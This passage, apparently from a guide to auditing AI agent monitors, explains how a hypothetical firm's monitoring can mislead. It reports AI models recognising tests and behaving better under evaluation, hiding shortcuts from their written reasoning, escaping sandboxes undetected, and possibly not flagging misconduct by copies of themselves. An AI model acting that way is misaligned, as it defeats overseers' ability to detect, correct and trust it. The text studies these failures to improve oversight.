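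### Agents that recognise tests

An engineer had programmed the car's software to recognise the laboratory, but AI models have started to recognise tests without being instructed to. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reported that frontier models are increasingly able to detect tests and adjust their behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November, found more signs than before that the model recognised it was under evaluation, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

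This matters when an auditor stages a situation for a live agent instead of planting finished records. Suppose Pellworth's agent breaks a rule in 2% of certain difficult refunds, but recognises 70% of staged ones and never breaks the rule in those. The auditor would measure a violation rate of 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate. The measured recall could also be wrong, because every violation used to test the monitor would come from a session in which the agent did not recognise the test.

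The clearest sign that an agent has recognised a test is that it behaves differently in staged and ordinary sessions of the same task. It is also worth searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests, though finding none proves little if the agent has stopped writing them down. The auditor can make a test harder to recognise by copying a real session up to the moment of temptation and letting the agent continue in a sandbox. This may not be enough. The 25 experts AISI interviewed for its May study disagreed about whether evidence from situations designed to tempt a model is meaningful at all. An auditor should therefore give more weight to finished records and samples of real sessions than to staged temptations.

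### Written reasoning that reveals less

Many monitors rely on the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring this reasoning a safety opportunity that might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affected it. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much worse when they had access only to an agent's actions and final answers than when they also had access to its reasoning.

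That reasoning is now becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can solve harder problems this way has less need to write down anything a monitor could use.

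AISI also tested whether models can leave out specified content when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

In another AISI test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of sessions, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all sessions. The test also used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Still, the result suggests that monitoring actions alone will not make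 up for less informative reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Better text prediction and some changes to architecture improved models' ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, this difficulty is a side effect of ordinary progress, and deployers should expect it with each new model.

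Training can also cause the problem by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had affected a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in what it wrote. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that could catch only the shortcuts a model mentions would have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end, yet its falling number of alerts would have looked like an improvement.

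This training run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

A standard audit could miss all of this. Pellworth's planted cases imitate the reasoning of the model the agent was using when the auditor wrote them. If a new model writes half as much reasoning, the monitor will still flag 90% of the old cases while missing far more of the real ones. Whenever the model changes, the auditor should have the new model produce fresh cases, including its own reasoning, and compare the monitor's results on the old and new cases.

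Running every case twice, with and without the written reasoning, is also useful. If the monitor flags 90% of cases with the reasoning and 65% without it, Pellworth knows that up to 25 points of the monitor's recall depend on something Pellworth doesn't control. It can then set the agent's permissions based on the lower figure. An agent that may pay out £500 without approval might have to ask a person above £200.

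Guan and colleagues suggest that deployers can slow the loss by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length. This uses more computing, but the smaller model can match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor. They also suggest asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its answers. Developers may be able to repair some of the damage in training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output. Monitoring improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become less useful, but three models are weak evidence that the same would happen in a commercial product.

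Deployers can do little if they don't know that a model's reasoning has changed. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work, and the people*, reported that in September 2026 researchers publicly disputed how far OpenAI's Astra had stopped showing its work. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants all leading developers to publish how much their models can do without written reasoning. A deployer could require that figure before buying a model.

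Findings in this area also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described the models' lack of control as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models had more control over their chains of thought. An auditor who relied on the March finding in an autumn report would have been using evidence about models that were no longer the latest.

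### Preparing for the audit

A firm that knows how an auditor will measure its monitoring can improve its results without improving the monitoring. Without making a false statement, it could bring in extra reviewers for the weeks of the test, lower the alert threshold for a month, or give the auditor cases the firm knows its monitor can catch.

The choice of test cases may matter most. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) tested one monitor with synthetic attacks generated by different methods. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. A company that chose its own method could therefore publish a recall of 99.8% or 77% for the same monitor, and both figures would be correct. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks are representative of what happens in use.

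Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing several methods before seeing any results and reporting the worst result alongside the average. If a firm reports a single figure, the regulator should ask which other methods it tried.

Extra staff and temporary thresholds leave traces in the records. Suppose Pellworth's reviewers spent an average of nine minutes per alert during the January audit and four minutes in February, while the number of alerts stayed the same. The January figures then reflect a level of effort the firm does not maintain. Spreading the test over the year would remedy this.

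### The strongest monitor or a mixture

A monitor can also fail because its judgements are too similar to the agent's. If both run on the same model, both may classify a false note in a customer's file as a harmless formality. A more serious worry is that a model pursuing aims of its own might fail to flag misconduct by another copy of itself.

The simplest remedy would be a monitor from a different developer, but there is a good case for using the strongest model available, even if it is the same model as the agent. A monitor has to understand what the agent did, and a weaker model may not follow a long series of technical steps. Most of the misconduct that deployers find also looks more like an agent going too far to finish a task than like a conspiracy, and there is no obvious reason for a strong model to hide that. But Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor gets better at monitoring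 a strong agent when it has more computing time, especially if it can read the agent's reasoning. A weaker model from another developer may therefore still be useful.

The auditor can look for shared blind spots by having the agent's model write 100 planted cases and an unrelated model write another 100 of the same types and difficulty. If Pellworth's monitor misses 24 of the first set and 10 of the second, the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and the monitor probably has trouble recognising misconduct by a model like itself.

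When Pellworth chooses a second monitor, the one with the lower overall score may be the better choice, because a second monitor improves recall only by catching cases the first one misses. Pellworth's present monitor flags 270 of the 300 planted cases and misses 30. If another copy of the same model caught three of those 30, combined recall would rise from 90% to 91%. An older model from another developer flags only 225 of the 300 cases, but these include 15 of the 30, so adding it would raise combined recall to 95%.

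A second monitor would also raise more false alarms. Pellworth's current monitor flags about 160,000 sessions a year. If the second flagged 1% of harmless sessions, and the first had flagged few of those, it could add as many as 97,000 false alarms a year. Pellworth could limit the extra work by having the second monitor read only the sessions in which the agent moved money or disclosed personal data. For most deployers, the best arrangement is probably to run the strongest model on every session and a different model on the sessions where a miss would do the most harm.

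### Whether audits create false assurance

Some people may conclude that audits do more harm than good, because a good result can mislead in so many ways. Few customers read past the word "audited", and a regulator with many firms to supervise may stop checking one that has passed. The audit then protects the firm more than its customers. AISI itself warns that a low miss rate could give false confidence in a monitor.

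False assurance does most harm when someone acts on it. Suppose Pellworth responds to a good audit by raising the agent's payment limit from £500 to £2,000. If each undetected theft then costs four times as much, the pipeline could miss only about 10% of cases, down from 41% in the first audit, without losses rising. If the audit result was too optimistic, customers would be at greater risk than if there had been no audit.

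But without an audit, customers and regulators would have to rely on the firm's own description. Before its first audit, Pellworth claimed to catch 95% of serious misconduct, when the true figure was probably no higher than 59%. The audit used an artificial test and a small sample, yet it corrected an error of at least 36 percentage points. Few of the problems described here could inflate a result by that much, and an auditor can look for most of them.

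The reply is persuasive only if the auditor words the finding narrowly. The criticism would be fair if the auditor wrote "Pellworth's monitoring is effective". It would be better to write that in January, a named version of the monitor flagged 270 of 300 planted cases of three types of misconduct, and that the result expires after a year, or sooner if the firm changes the agent's model, tools or uses. AISI was similarly careful when it used a monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations. It checked the monitor against examples that people had found by hand, and presented the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

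An expiry condition also changes the firm's incentives. If Pellworth raised the payment limit or gave the agent a new tool, it would lose the right to quote the January figure until someone had tested the monitor again.
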